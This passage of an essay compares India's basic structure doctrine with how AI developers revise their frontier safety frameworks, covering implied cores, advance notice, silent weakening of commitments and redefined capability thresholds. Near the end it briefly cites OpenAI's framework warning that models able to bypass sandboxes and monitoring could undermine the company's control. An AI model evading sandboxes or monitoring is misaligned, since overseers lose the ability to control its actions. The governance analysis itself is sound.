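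The owners of Minerva Mills, a textile company that the government had nationalised, challenged the amendment, and in 1980 all five judges held both clauses void. Clause 5 was itself an amendment, so it could be valid only if Parliament already had the power to make it. Under Kesavananda, Parliament's power was limited, and Chief Justice Y. V. Chandrachud wrote that the holder of a limited power cannot use it to make that power unlimited. A manager authorised to spend up to £10,000, for instance, cannot sign a memo raising the limit to £10 million. Clause 4 was void as well, because Parliament would be free to ignore a limit that no court may enforce.

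The argument is sound, but it depends on the premise that the amending power was limited from the start. If the six dissenters in Kesavananda had been right that the power was unlimited, clause 5 would only have described existing law. Chandrachud had been one of those six. By 1980 he was applying the majority's rule as precedent, and the doctrine had gained the support of judges who had first opposed it.

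The Court also struck down an extension of Article 31C by four votes to one, with Justice P. N. Bhagwati dissenting. The extension had shielded laws that pursued any of the constitution's Directive Principles, a list of social and economic goals that courts do not enforce directly. The majority held that the balance between these goals and the fundamental rights was itself a basic feature. A drafter making a list in advance could easily have missed this feature because it is a relation between two parts of the document.

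### How judges infer a feature

Indian judges have used several kinds of evidence, most often starting with the Preamble because it states the aims of the whole Constitution in a few lines. Mudholkar had called it "an epitome of the basic features", and all the majority judges in Kesavananda relied on it to some degree.

A second source is repetition. As Sinha describes the method, judges look for groups of provisions that share an aim, then ask whether that aim is vital to holding the constitution together. Judicial independence, for example, has no article of its own, but a judge can infer that it is the shared aim of the separate provisions protecting judges' tenure, salaries and conduct. Parliament would also find it difficult to abolish such an aim unnoticed, because it would have to change several articles.

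Judges also use history. The judges in Kesavananda read the Preamble in light of the Objectives Resolution, which the Constituent Assembly adopted in January 1947 and worked from when it drafted the constitution. They found the Assembly's debates less helpful, because judges on opposite sides quoted them to support opposite conclusions.

Chandrachud described a more general method in 1975. For each feature that someone claims to be basic, the judge should examine its place in the scheme of the constitution, its purpose, and how losing it would affect the constitution's integrity. The judge then has questions to answer in the judgment, rather than just asserting that the feature is important.

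None of this prevents judges from finding what they want. Sinha reports the legal scholar Upendra Baxi's criticism that a judge may ascribe a purpose to the text and then claim to have discovered it. The same method can also lead to opposite conclusions, as it did with the right to property. Nani Palkhivala, who led the argument against the government in Kesavananda, thought property essential because other freedoms depend on it. A newspaper, for example, needs secure premises. The Court decided that property was never part of the basic structure, and Parliament removed it from the fundamental rights in 1978.

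Amendments can also change the evidence courts use to identify the unamendable core. The Forty-second Amendment added the words "socialist" and "secular" to the Preamble, and the Court in Minerva Mills praised them as consistent with the constitution's philosophy. In 1997 the Court described socialism as a basic feature. Judges could have reached this result from the Directive Principles of 1950, which already called for a wide distribution of resources. But a majority governing under emergency powers had strengthened the case for treating its own programme as unamendable. German doctrine avoids this problem by allowing no additions to its list of unamendable principles.

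### The identity and width tests

Equality is a basic feature, but the Court must still decide whether a particular amendment destroys it. In *M. Nagaraj v. Union of India* (2006), it applied two tests to amendments that let the state reserve promotions in government jobs for members of historically disadvantaged castes and tribes.

Under the identity test, a court considers whether the constitution would still be recognisably the same after the change. Under the width test, it considers how much power the amendment grants and what limits remain on its use. The judges upheld the amendments because a state still had to show that the groups were disadvantaged and under-represented, keep within a ceiling on reserved posts, and respect the needs of efficient administration. The Court suggested that if the amendments had removed these controls, the constitutional guarantee of equal opportunity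 would have collapsed.

A year later, in *I. R. Coelho v. State of Tamil Nadu*, the Supreme Court of India looked at how an amendment affects people's rights, whatever its form. Of the two tests in *Nagaraj*, the width test is probably more useful, because a reviewer can apply it by listing the controls that survive. The identity test is harder to apply. Almost no single amendment changes the identity of a long constitution, so a judge who considers one change at a time may miss a gradual loss, as the dissenters in *Klass* warned.

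### The case for inference: a delegated power

Defenders of the Indian approach start by distinguishing the people's power to make a constitution from parliament's power to amend it. Roznai calls the first the primary constituent power and the second a secondary one, which the constitution creates. The amending body is a delegate or trustee that holds authority under the constitution, for the constitution's purposes, and only while the constitution exists.

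A delegate who destroys the document that appointed them is no longer acting under it, so every amending power has implied limits, even if the drafters wrote none. A list such as Germany's makes some of those limits explicit.

The same theory limits the powers the delegate may pass on. Sikri thought Article 31C void partly because it let state legislatures override fundamental rights, which in effect gave them a share of the amending power that Article 368 had given to Parliament alone. He cited a 1919 case in which the Privy Council, then the highest court of the British Empire, doubted whether a Canadian provincial legislature could create a new lawmaking body and give it the legislature's own powers.

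Roznai thinks the people can use their primary power to replace the constitution, including its most basic principles, but a parliament cannot claim to be exercising that power when it passes an amendment. The judges who decided Golaknath had similarly suggested that Parliament might summon a new constituent assembly if the country wanted to change the fundamental rights.

### Objection: the text contains no such limit

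The government's lawyers pointed out in Kesavananda that the drafters of Germany's constitution had written an explicit limit on amendment and India's drafters had not. India's Assembly also required the states' consent for some amendments, which shows it knew how to restrict them. It presumably meant to leave everything else open to amendment. Ray added that all parts of a constitution are essential, so judges have no basis for calling only some of them essential.

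Sikri accepted that every provision mattered but denied that all mattered equally. He replied that any article could be amended provided that the "basic foundation and structure" remained. Sudhir Krishnaswamy, whose book on the doctrine Sinha discusses, bases it on the many provisions that together establish judicial review and limited government, so he does not think it needs a single clause to support it. Khanna gave a simpler answer, that the word "amendment" in the text itself contains the limit.

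Khanna's reply succeeds against the extreme case, because replacing the whole constitution is hard to describe as amending it. Article 368 now allows Parliament to amend "by way of addition, variation or repeal any provision", but repealing a provision differs from repealing the whole. The word "amendment" cannot establish that federalism belongs to the core and property does not, so any limit beyond the ban on complete replacement depends on the methods of inference. On this view, the dissenters were wrong to think that the power had no limit, but right that the text does not contain the list of features that later judges enforced.

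### Objection: nobody elected the judges

India's 1971 election put this question to voters more directly than most elections do. Nayak notes that eight of the ten party manifestos called for constitutional changes to restore Parliament's supremacy. The Congress party won the two-thirds majority it needed to make them, but two years later seven judges ruled that Parliament's power to amend the constitution was limited.

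Defenders reply that a general election decides who governs for five years, and that many people voted for Congress because they wanted land reform or disliked the alternatives, but none voted to let Parliament abolish elections. On Roznai's theory, the winner of an election receives only the delegated power. Events also supported the judges. Within a few years the government jailed opponents and postponed elections, and when it finally called one in 1977, voters removed it.

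The reply has the same weakness as in the German case, because India's Constituent Assembly also lacked a full popular mandate. Provincial legislators, elected under a franchise that excluded most adults, chose most of its members, and the country held no referendum on the constitution. If such a body could speak for the people, it is not obvious why a Parliament elected by universal suffrage could not.

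The government that took office in 1977 proposed a bill requiring a referendum for any amendment that impaired the secular or democratic character of the constitution, abridged fundamental rights, damaged free elections or compromised the independence of the judiciary. The lower house passed the provision, but the upper house rejected it. A referendum would have let voters overrule the judges on a specific amendment. The only remaining options are for a new bench to reconsider the judges' ruling, as Ray attempted in 1975, or for the country to adopt a new constitution.

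### Objection: judges protect their own power

The 2015 ruling on judicial appointments is the easiest place to test Nelson's complaint that Indian judges value their own independence above other essential features. The constitution originally required the President, who acts on the government's advice, to consult senior judges before appointing new ones. In 1993 the Court interpreted this to mean that the judges' recommendation took priority over the government's view. From then on a group of the most senior judges, known as the collegium, effectively chose their colleagues.

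Parliament passed the Ninety-ninth Amendment in 2014 almost unanimously, and more than half the states ratified it. It replaced the collegium with a commission of six: the Chief Justice, the next two most senior judges, the law minister, and two "eminent persons" chosen by a committee of the prime minister, the Chief Justice and an opposition leader. Any two members could block a candidate. In October 2015 the Court struck the amendment down by four votes to one.

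The majority reasoned that independent courts are a basic feature, that independence depends on who appoints the judges, and that judges must therefore have the leading role in appointments. The India Forum reports that the judges also objected to the veto, which would have let the two eminent persons, or one of them and the law minister, reject someone whom all three judges supported.

A serious argument for this result is that a core enforced only by judges gives little protection if the government can choose the judges. The government is the largest litigant in Indian courts, and in 1973 it punished three judges for their votes by denying them promotion.

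But the majority went further than that argument requires. Many democracies with independent courts give politicians a large part in choosing judges. In Germany, for example, the two chambers of parliament elect the members of the Constitutional Court. Justice Chelameswar, who dissented, agreed that judicial independence was a basic feature but denied that the judges' priority in appointments was the only way to secure it. The arrangement the majority protected also came mainly from the Court's own 1993 ruling, not from the 1950 text. The judges conceded that the collegium worked poorly and invited proposals to improve it.

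The objection succeeds against the 2015 decision, though it does not discredit the doctrine in general. The judges had no personal stake in whether Parliament could silence its critics in 1973 or declare its power unlimited in 1980, beyond a court's ordinary interest in being obeyed. In 2015 they decided who would choose their successors, and no other body could review that decision.

### Whether "revise" includes "abandon"

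Of the arguments for an implied core, Khanna's is the easiest to extend by analogy to a safety framework, because it depends only on a document and a power to change it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for updates, and Anthropic's policy provides for changes. Updating a framework means keeping it while bringing it up to date. A developer that deleted its capability thresholds, evaluations and safeguards, and published the rest under the old name, would have abandoned the framework, and a reviewer could refuse to call this an update. "Change" is a looser word and would give a reviewer weaker grounds for refusing.

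The delegated-power argument does not fit Anthropic well, because its Board is not acting as anyone's delegate when it revises its own policy. Roznai's theory does not stop an author from withdrawing its own document and writing another. A rule that "revise" excludes "abandon" would at most oblige the Board to admit that it was replacing the framework. That admission would still matter to the customers, staff and regulators who rely on the framework, since a company will find it harder to present a replacement as routine maintenance.

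Minerva Mills would matter a great deal if a developer placed its core with another body and left the Board only a limited power to revise. Suppose a later version added the sentence "The company may change any part of this framework at any time and for any reason." A reviewer could reject the sentence because the Board would be using a limited power to give itself an unlimited one. The reviewer could not make that objection if the sentence had been in the first version, since the Board's power would have been unlimited from the beginning. People deciding how much to rely on a framework should therefore read the revision clause in the earliest version as well as the current one.

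A reviewer could also infer basic features from an aim that several provisions share. Anthropic's provisions on Risk Reports, external review, redactions and anonymous reporting by staff all aim to let people other than the company's leaders check its claims about risk. A reviewer might treat that aim as basic. The company could then change how often it publishes the reports, but the reviewer would reject a revision that kept the reports and ended every form of outside checking.

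Reviewers would have disagreed about whether Anthropic could drop its pause commitment, as it did in February 2026. One could argue that the framework lost its identity without the commitment, which gave the thresholds their force by stating what would happen if the safeguards were not ready. Another could answer that the new version was still the same kind of document because it kept thresholds and safeguards and added more public reporting. The width test would focus the dispute on what still prevented the company from continuing development when its safeguards fell short. Thirteen Indian judges wrote eleven opinions on a comparable question and decided it by one vote, and a developer that chose an implied core would have to accept that its reviewers might split as closely.

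India's Supreme Court already had the power to invalidate laws when it announced the basic structure doctrine. A developer would have to give its reviewer that power in writing, for example:

> The company may revise this framework but may not abandon its basic structure. The reviewer decides whether a proposed revision would abandon that structure, and no revision takes effect without that decision.

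The 2015 ruling suggests one exception, for revisions to how the company selects, pays or dismisses the reviewer, because the reviewer would be judging its own position. The framework could send those revisions to a different body and explicitly state the reviewer's minimum term and independence, so that the reviewer never has to infer them in its own favour.

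## Notice: knowing in advance which revisions are barred

In *Golaknath*, a 1967 case before India's Supreme Court, lawyers argued that Parliament could not amend the constitution's basic features. Justice K. N. Wanchoo objected that without a complete catalogue of those features, Parliament would "never be able to know" which amendments it could make (quoted in Khamroi, *"Dead Hand" Rule or Constitutional Guardian*). The Court still adopted this limit, known as the basic structure doctrine, six years later, and it has never published a catalogue.

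Wanchoo was complaining about a lack of notice. People who are bound by a core or rely on it have notice if they can know in advance which revisions it rules out. Wanchoo had only Parliament in mind, but a safety framework has a wider audience, and some of its readers need notice more than the developer does.

### Who needs to know

If a developer drafts a new version of its framework and reorganises its teams around it before learning that the reviewer will reject it, the developer has to undo the work. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* models this problem for regulators in general. If a regulator sets the required level of care only after firms have acted, the firms that guessed wrong must pay to adjust. A developer can avoid most of this rework by asking the reviewer first, and its framework can require this.

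Asking a reviewer first helps staff and investors much less, because they make their decisions long before any revision reaches the reviewer. An engineer may join a company partly because it has promised to pause if its safeguards are not ready. An investor would want to know before buying shares whether that promise is permanent, since keeping it could delay a product for months.

Rival developers need notice because some frameworks depend on what competitors do. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) cites a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's framework has let the company consider risk relative to competitors since version 3.0. Matching a rival's promise is a burden, and a developer will be slower to accept it if it cannot tell whether the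 promise will last. If one developer drops a safeguard, clauses like these give others a reason to follow.

Members of the public are the least able to find out which revisions are barred. They cannot ask the reviewer for a ruling, and most will never read the framework. An implied core gives them some assurance, since they can expect the reviewer to stop the developer from gutting the framework. But a person who cares about a particular promise, such as outside testing for biological risks, cannot tell whether the core includes it.

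### How India's core has grown

Khamroi has compiled a table of ten features that the Court has recognised since Kesavananda. Khamroi describes the list as non-exhaustive, and it omits equality, for example, which the Court treated as basic in 2006. The table below compares the ten with the lists that six of the majority judges gave in 1973. The years are those of the earliest law report that Khamroi cites for each feature.

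| Feature | Year | Similar item on a 1973 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Balance between fundamental rights and Directive Principles | 1980 | No |
| Effective access to justice | 1980 | No |
| Rule of law and judicial review | 1981 | No |
| Social and economic justice | 1981 | Yes, the welfare state |
| Independence of the judiciary | 1982 | No |
| Parliamentary democracy | 1993 | Yes |
| Federalism | 1994 | Yes |
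| Secularism | 1994 | Yes |
| Separation of powers | 2000 | Yes |
| Judges' priority in judicial appointments | 2016 | No |

A careful reader of the 1973 judgment could therefore have predicted about half of the ten. Four of the other five concern the courts. The judges may have had more occasion to rule on courts than on other subjects, but the pattern also fits Nelson's complaint that they favour their own institution. The features inferred by a developer's reviewer might likewise cluster around access to information and the reviewer's own role.

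Naming a feature does not settle what it covers. In *When Labels Matter*, Sharma and Gupta describe how the Supreme Court has alternated between calling India's constitution "federal" and "quasi-federal", and how the "quasi-federal" label has often led it to approve more power for the central government. A state government that knew federalism was a basic feature still could not be sure how much of its authority was protected.

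Written commitments in safety frameworks can also be unclear. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and its critics disagreed over what the company's framework required for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

The uncertainty in India is greatest in borderline cases. People didn't need a list of protected features to know that the Court would reject a one-party state, just as they wouldn't need one to know that a reviewer would reject a revision deleting every capability threshold. But developers rarely propose anything so drastic. Most revisions resemble Anthropic's decision to narrow who receives its unredacted Risk Reports, where informed people could disagree about whether the change affected an implied core at all.

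### Waman Rao and the cut-off date

The Court faced the problem of surprise in *Waman Rao v. Union of India* (1981). The case concerned the Ninth Schedule, a list of statutes at the end of the constitution that Parliament created in 1951 to protect land reform laws from challenges based on fundamental rights. Each addition to the list was a constitutional amendment, so after Kesavananda any addition might violate the basic structure, including those made in the 1950s and 1960s.

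The judges upheld amendments that had added laws to the Schedule before 24 April 1973, the date of Kesavananda, but left those made on or after that day open to challenge. Parliament could not have taken account of a doctrine that the Court had not yet announced, and owners and tenants had arranged their affairs around the older laws.

Even this simple rule needed clarification. In its 2007 Coelho judgment, the Supreme Court of India recorded that, after Waman Rao, a bench had asked for a larger one to reconsider that decision because of "apparent inconsistencies". The nine judges in Coelho confirmed the date, 26 years after the Court had chosen it.

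The cut-off gave Parliament notice of the core's existence but not of its contents. When the Court recognised a further feature in 1980 or 1994, it set no new date for that feature, and it could strike down the amendment under challenge as soon as it identified the feature the amendment damaged.

By analogy, a developer could avoid surprise by letting the reviewer apply a newly inferred commitment only to later revisions. That would be fair to the developer, but the first revision to destroy any unlisted commitment would always succeed. For a commitment to pause development, one such revision may be enough to do the damage. A safer version would follow Waman Rao and exempt only revisions made before the framework had a core. Developers would still face some surprise, but the other parties would keep their protection.

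### Kaplow on the cost of rules and standards

The legal economist Louis Kaplow worked out when giving people advance notice of what the law requires is worth the effort. His *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A lawmaker decides the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 50 km/h, while a court decides much of the content of a standard afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

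A rule usually takes more effort to create than a standard, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, but less effort to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that later judges them. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily work out how it applies to their plans.

Kaplow treats the level of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard, since a rule can be simple or complicated. This matters for an enumerated core because a listed item such as "human dignity" can still be a standard, whereas a promise to publish a risk assessment every six months is a rule.

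A rule takes extra work once, while a standard takes extra work each time someone applies it. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a developer revises its framework twice a year. The figures below are invented and count working days for all the staff involved. The list in the example contains only concrete rules.

| Invented costs, in working days | Enumerated core | Implied core |
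|---|---|---|
| Writing the core | 300 | 20 |
| Developer checks one revision | 5 | 25 |
| Reviewer decides on one revision | 5 | 45 |
| Total after 4 revisions (two years) | 340 | 300 |
| Total after 10 revisions (five years) | 400 | 720 |

The list takes 280 more days to write but saves 60 days on each revision. It saves time overall from the fifth revision, in the third year (280 ÷ 60 ≈ 4.7).

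Counting outsiders' time further strengthens the case for the list. If ten outside groups each spend one day checking a revision against the list, but five days working out whether it violates an implied core, the total saving rises to 100 days per revision. The list would then save at least as much time as it took to produce by the third revision. A developer that counted only its own time might choose the implied core even when the list was better for the developer and outsiders combined.

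By the same calculation, if a list's items become outdated and the developer has to rewrite it from scratch every two years, it never reaches the fifth revision, and the implied core takes less work, counting only the developer's and reviewer's effort. Companies also revise their policies at different rates. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, nearly three times a year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has only two published versions, and at that rate a list could take more than a decade to save as much work as it took to write.

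The example leaves out the harm from mistakes, which could be much larger than any of these costs. A list may omit the commitment that turns out to matter most, and a reviewer may misjudge what the framework depends on. Kaplow's argument therefore supports writing down commitments that drafters can identify with confidence and that many people will need to check, but it gives little support for a long list of guesses.

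### Revisions that nobody can see

Knowing what the core protects helps only people who can tell when a revision has affected it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and measured how much of each revision readers could learn from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or announcement.

Zhu traced each commitment individually from one version to the next and counted a change as material if it altered any of six things: the scope, the trigger or threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer will disclose, or what must follow from a result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, for example, but renumbering a section is not. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would know about the change.

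The main figures come from eight pairs of consecutive versions for which the developer had published an account. They contained 392 material changes:

- For 140, the account identified the change and its direction.
- For 134, it mentioned the commitment or the general type of commitment, without the substance or direction of the change.
- For 118, it did not point to the change at all.

The last group is 30% of the total, which Zhu calls the lenient rate. The strict rate, which also counts the middle group as silent, is 64%.

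Across twelve pairs, including four from xAI, which published no accounts, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Counting the 173 newly added commitments as changes lowers that share to just under half. On the strict reading, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Some of the silent changes are ones a core might protect. Before 2025, OpenAI's framework committed the company to continue enabling outside research and government access. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the changelog's twelve items covered the change. In version 3.0, Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its pause commitment, but its explanation left out the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu also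 found nine files whose text developers had changed while keeping the same address or version label, and two of those changes were material.

Some caution is needed with these numbers because Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A model from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first pass, and Zhu adjudicated 244 of the 710 commitments individually and spot-checked the rest. To test the coding, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material but less well on whether an account had announced a change. On the second question, their scores on a standard measure of agreement were 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

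Most of that disagreement was over whether changes were announced or partly announced, which affects the strict rate. The coders agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether the account pointed to the change at all, so the 30% figure is better supported. But it also depends on judgement, since Zhu had moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced during an earlier re-examination. Zhu's claim that developers are quieter about weakening than strengthening is better supported than either percentage, because it holds in seven of the eight pairs.

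The study implies that a reviewer who relied on changelogs would miss a large part of what an unamendable core is supposed to catch. This problem is worse for an implied core. Several small changes may together remove something basic, so a reviewer who has to infer the core from the whole document needs to see every change. If the core is a list of five commitments, the reviewer can check those five in each new version, whatever the changelog contains.

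A redline, which marks every difference between two versions, would solve most of this. Zhu tested one on Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries published with it omitted two of them on the strict reading. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions but not for the change to version 3.0, the largest one, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes. A redline does not show which changes matter, so Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Current duties in California and the EU do not require such a list.

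Whether the core is enumerated or implied, developers would have to publish the redline and the list of changes before a revision takes effect. Under the deadlines Anthropic and OpenAI now set themselves, staff, rivals and the public may not see a revision until it is too late to object.

### Whether uncertainty is useful

Defenders of an implied core can answer that clear limits help anyone who wants to go right up to them. A developer that knows exactly which five commitments are protected can weaken all the others without worry, while one that is unsure may leave alone a commitment that might be protected.

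*Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) describes a related effect in governments that are sometimes unable to enforce their laws. If a government ignores an obvious breach of a rule, everyone learns that it lacks the capacity to enforce. If it takes no action under a standard, observers cannot tell whether it was unable to act or thought the conduct acceptable, so some will comply.

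This applies quite well to a reviewer with few powers, which is what most developers would probably appoint. Such a reviewer would lose its authority at once if it failed to stop the deletion of a listed commitment, but would keep some if it let a doubtful revision pass under an implied core. However, the effect depends on the developer not knowing how strong the reviewer is, and a company that appointed the reviewer, pays it and wrote its terms of reference would know. The uncertainty might affect a company's rivals more than the company itself.

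The same uncertainty can also deter good revisions. Under an implied core, a cautious lawyer might have advised Anthropic against dropping its rigid lists of controls, because they were the most concrete part of the document. The company would then have kept safeguards that it considered badly designed.

India's experience suggests that this chilling effect need not be large. Parliament passed 29 amendments between 1951 and 1972, about 1.3 a year, and 70 more in the 42 years to 2014, about 1.7 a year, so the doctrine did not stop it from amending the constitution. The count doesn't include amendments the government considered and abandoned, and many of those that passed were minor. Still, Parliament's record counts against the prediction that an implied core would paralyse a developer.

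The risk that developers will promise less is harder to dismiss, because India's experience is no evidence against it. Parliament inherited a constitution it had not written and could not shorten at will. A developer writes its framework voluntarily, so it could respond to an uncertain core by committing to less from the start or by moving promises into non-binding text. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy already separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry, although no core was in force.

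An implied core adds to this temptation because reviewers may treat several provisions with the same aim as evidence that the aim is basic. Each further provision on outside testing would then make it harder for the developer to cut back on outside testing later, so a company that wanted to keep its freedom would write one vague sentence on the subject instead of six precise ones. A list also gives developers a reason to be cautious, but only about the items on it. They can make detailed promises elsewhere without wondering whether they have made them permanent.

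## Loophole-seeking: revisions that keep the words and remove the protection

A developer can escape a listed commitment without changing its wording by changing an unlisted provision that the commitment depends on, redefining one of its terms, or reading it narrowly. It can also change the text shortly before the commitment would start to bind. Governments have used all four methods on constitutions.

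The AI cases below show what developers already do with ordinary commitments; none involved an unamendable core. There is little evidence of what the companies intended, and "loophole-seeking" here describes only the effect on the protection.

### Changing what a protected clause depends on

The Ninth Schedule, India's list of statutes shielded from challenges based on fundamental rights, began with 13 land reform laws. Under Article 31B of the constitution, the shield covers even laws that courts had struck down before Parliament listed them. Parliament could therefore leave the wording of the right to equality unchanged and exempt any statute from it by adding that statute to the schedule.

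By 2007 the Schedule had grown to 284 laws. Most concerned land, but in 1975 Parliament added the Maintenance of Internal Security Act, under which the government was jailing opponents without trial. In 1994 it added a Tamil Nadu law that reserved 69 percent of college places and state jobs for disadvantaged groups, although the Supreme Court had set a general ceiling of 50 percent.

The Coelho case of 2007 concerned land laws from Tamil Nadu and West Bengal that courts had struck down and Parliament had then put on the Schedule. Nine judges held unanimously that courts must examine what such a law does to people's rights, and must deny it the Schedule's protection if that effect damages the basic structure. They were troubled that Article 31B sets no criteria for what may go on the Schedule, so that without review Parliament could nullify the fundamental rights one statute at a time.

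Russia's 1993 constitution explicitly bars parliament from altering Chapters 1, 2 and 9, which cover the foundations of the state, individual rights and the amendment procedure. Only a Constitutional Assembly can replace them, by drafting a new constitution, and parliament has never passed the law needed to convene one. Parliament can amend the other chapters with large majorities and the consent of two thirds of the regions.

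President Vladimir Putin's 2020 amendments changed only those other chapters. Article 46, in Chapter 2, still gives everyone the right to take a human rights complaint to an international body. But the amended Article 79, in Chapter 3, makes that right much less useful, because it provides that Russia will not carry out such a body's decision if the decision rests on a reading of a treaty that conflicts with the Russian constitution. A 2015 statute had already created a similar power to refuse.

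The amendments did the same with presidential terms. Article 81, in Chapter 4, had limited a president to two terms in a row. Parliament deleted "in a row", which on its own would have tightened the limit, but added that terms already served would not count, so Putin could stand again in 2024 and 2030. He signed the amending law on 14 March 2020 and asked the Constitutional Court to check it against the protected chapters. The Court approved all of it two days later. The same amendments allowed the upper house to dismiss the Court's judges at the president's request.

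Germany's eternity clause has a gap of this kind because it does not name the court that enforces it. Until December 2024, much of what protected the Federal Constitutional Court's independence was in an ordinary statute that a simple majority could change. Poland's new governing majority showed the danger in 2015 when it required 13 of the Constitutional Tribunal's 15 judges to sit on major cases and two thirds of them to agree, which would have left the Tribunal barely able to rule.

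The German parliament moved the Constitutional Court's main safeguards into Articles 93 and 94 of the Basic Law. These articles now fix the Court's independence from the other branches, its two panels of eight judges, their 12-year terms and the ban on re-election. But parliament left the two-thirds requirement for electing judges in the ordinary statute, and the eternity clause does not list the new text. A two-thirds majority can therefore repeal that text, unless the Court finds that Article 20's principles of democracy and separated powers imply part of it.

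Safety frameworks have many such supporting provisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Two developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare versions.

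Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places in its safety commitments. It had committed to having outside testers try to break its safeguards, but the August version states only that the company "may" give such testers unredacted copies of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify". The February version was a draft with many placeholders, so some of its promises may have been provisional.

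Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. It had promised to keep updating its safety cases (structured arguments that a model's risk is low enough) after release. It now says it "may" update them if monitoring shows a need. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

If a core had listed only the promise not to release a model whose risks the company judges unacceptable, every one of these revisions would have left that promise intact. But outsiders would have had fewer ways to tell whether the company was keeping it, because outside testing, updated evidence and identifiable decision-makers all help them check. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text, and that their scores involve judgement. In a larger comparison of framework versions, Zhu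 also found more weakening than strengthening among changes to existing commitments.

### Redefining a term

In June 1975 the Allahabad High Court annulled Indira Gandhi's 1971 election to Parliament. Indian law barred candidates from using government officials in their campaigns, and one official, Yashpal Kapoor, had worked on her campaign before he left government service in January 1971. The judge treated her as a candidate from 29 December 1970, when she made clear that she would stand.

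That August, Parliament retroactively changed the statutory definition of "candidate" so that a person became one only on nomination. Gandhi was nominated on 1 February 1971, after Kapoor had left. Parliament also declared that officials carrying out their normal duties were not assisting a campaign, which exempted those who had built platforms for her speeches. The ban on using officials remained, but it no longer applied to what she had done.

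Her defeated opponent, Raj Narain, argued that these changes violated the basic structure. The Supreme Court upheld them and restored her election. Most of the judges reasoned that the doctrine limits constitutional amendments and does not apply to ordinary statutes, so the implied core did not restrict definitions in a lower-ranking text. Similarly, a developer can define important terms in an evaluation protocol or a model's release documents, and a reviewer limited to the framework itself could not object to those definitions.

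Google DeepMind's revision changed definitions inside the framework. The company promises safeguards once a model reaches a "Critical Capability Level". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) set these levels in February of that year, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0, reworded them in September:

| Capability | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
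| Speeding up AI research | "Can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "Has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially "from historical rates" |
| Cyberattacks | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, or drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
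| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Significantly helps a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols, substantially raising the ability to cause mass casualties | Helps low to medium resourced actors in reference scenarios, causing additional expected harm at severe scale |

The company changed the research threshold in three ways. It dropped the number, although "e.g." had made it only an example. It deleted "Can or", so the model's ability to accelerate research no longer counts until someone has used it that way. And it replaced a fixed baseline with one that can move.

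The moving baseline may matter most. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI progress ran at a rate of 1 a year until 2024, 1.5 in 2025, 1.8 in 2026 and 2.2 in 2027. The 2027 rate would be 2.2 times the 2020–2024 rate, which passes the old example, but only 1.3 times the average of the previous two years. The company could then reasonably deny that the acceleration was substantial. Anthropic's equivalent threshold still uses a doubling.

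In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described the new definitions as "sharpened". Some changes widened the framework. The weapons threshold now includes actors with medium resources, and the company's pre-release review now also covers large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research. But the new wording makes it harder to prove that a model has crossed the research or cyber threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the new research threshold, and its list of past changes gives only a date for version 3.0.

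An unamendable core that protected the promise to apply safeguards at Critical Capability Levels would not have stopped this revision. Drafters would also have to list the thresholds in the core, or at least bar the company from making them harder to reach.

### Reading a clause narrowly

When a developer adopts a narrow reading of a commitment, it revises nothing, so a reviewer with power only over revisions has nothing to decide. Russia's term limit barred more than two terms "in a row", and that phrase let Putin return as president in 2012 after four years as prime minister. Courts sometimes adopt narrow readings themselves, as the German majority did with the word "affected" in Klass.

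In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the risk and lists safeguards for each capability level. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition.

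The risk description warns that models able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks. The warning begins with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI did not put the misalignment safeguards in place. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It promised to clarify this in future versions. The heading of the safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", somewhat supports OpenAI's reading, since the safeguards would address a risk that arises only when both capabilities are present.

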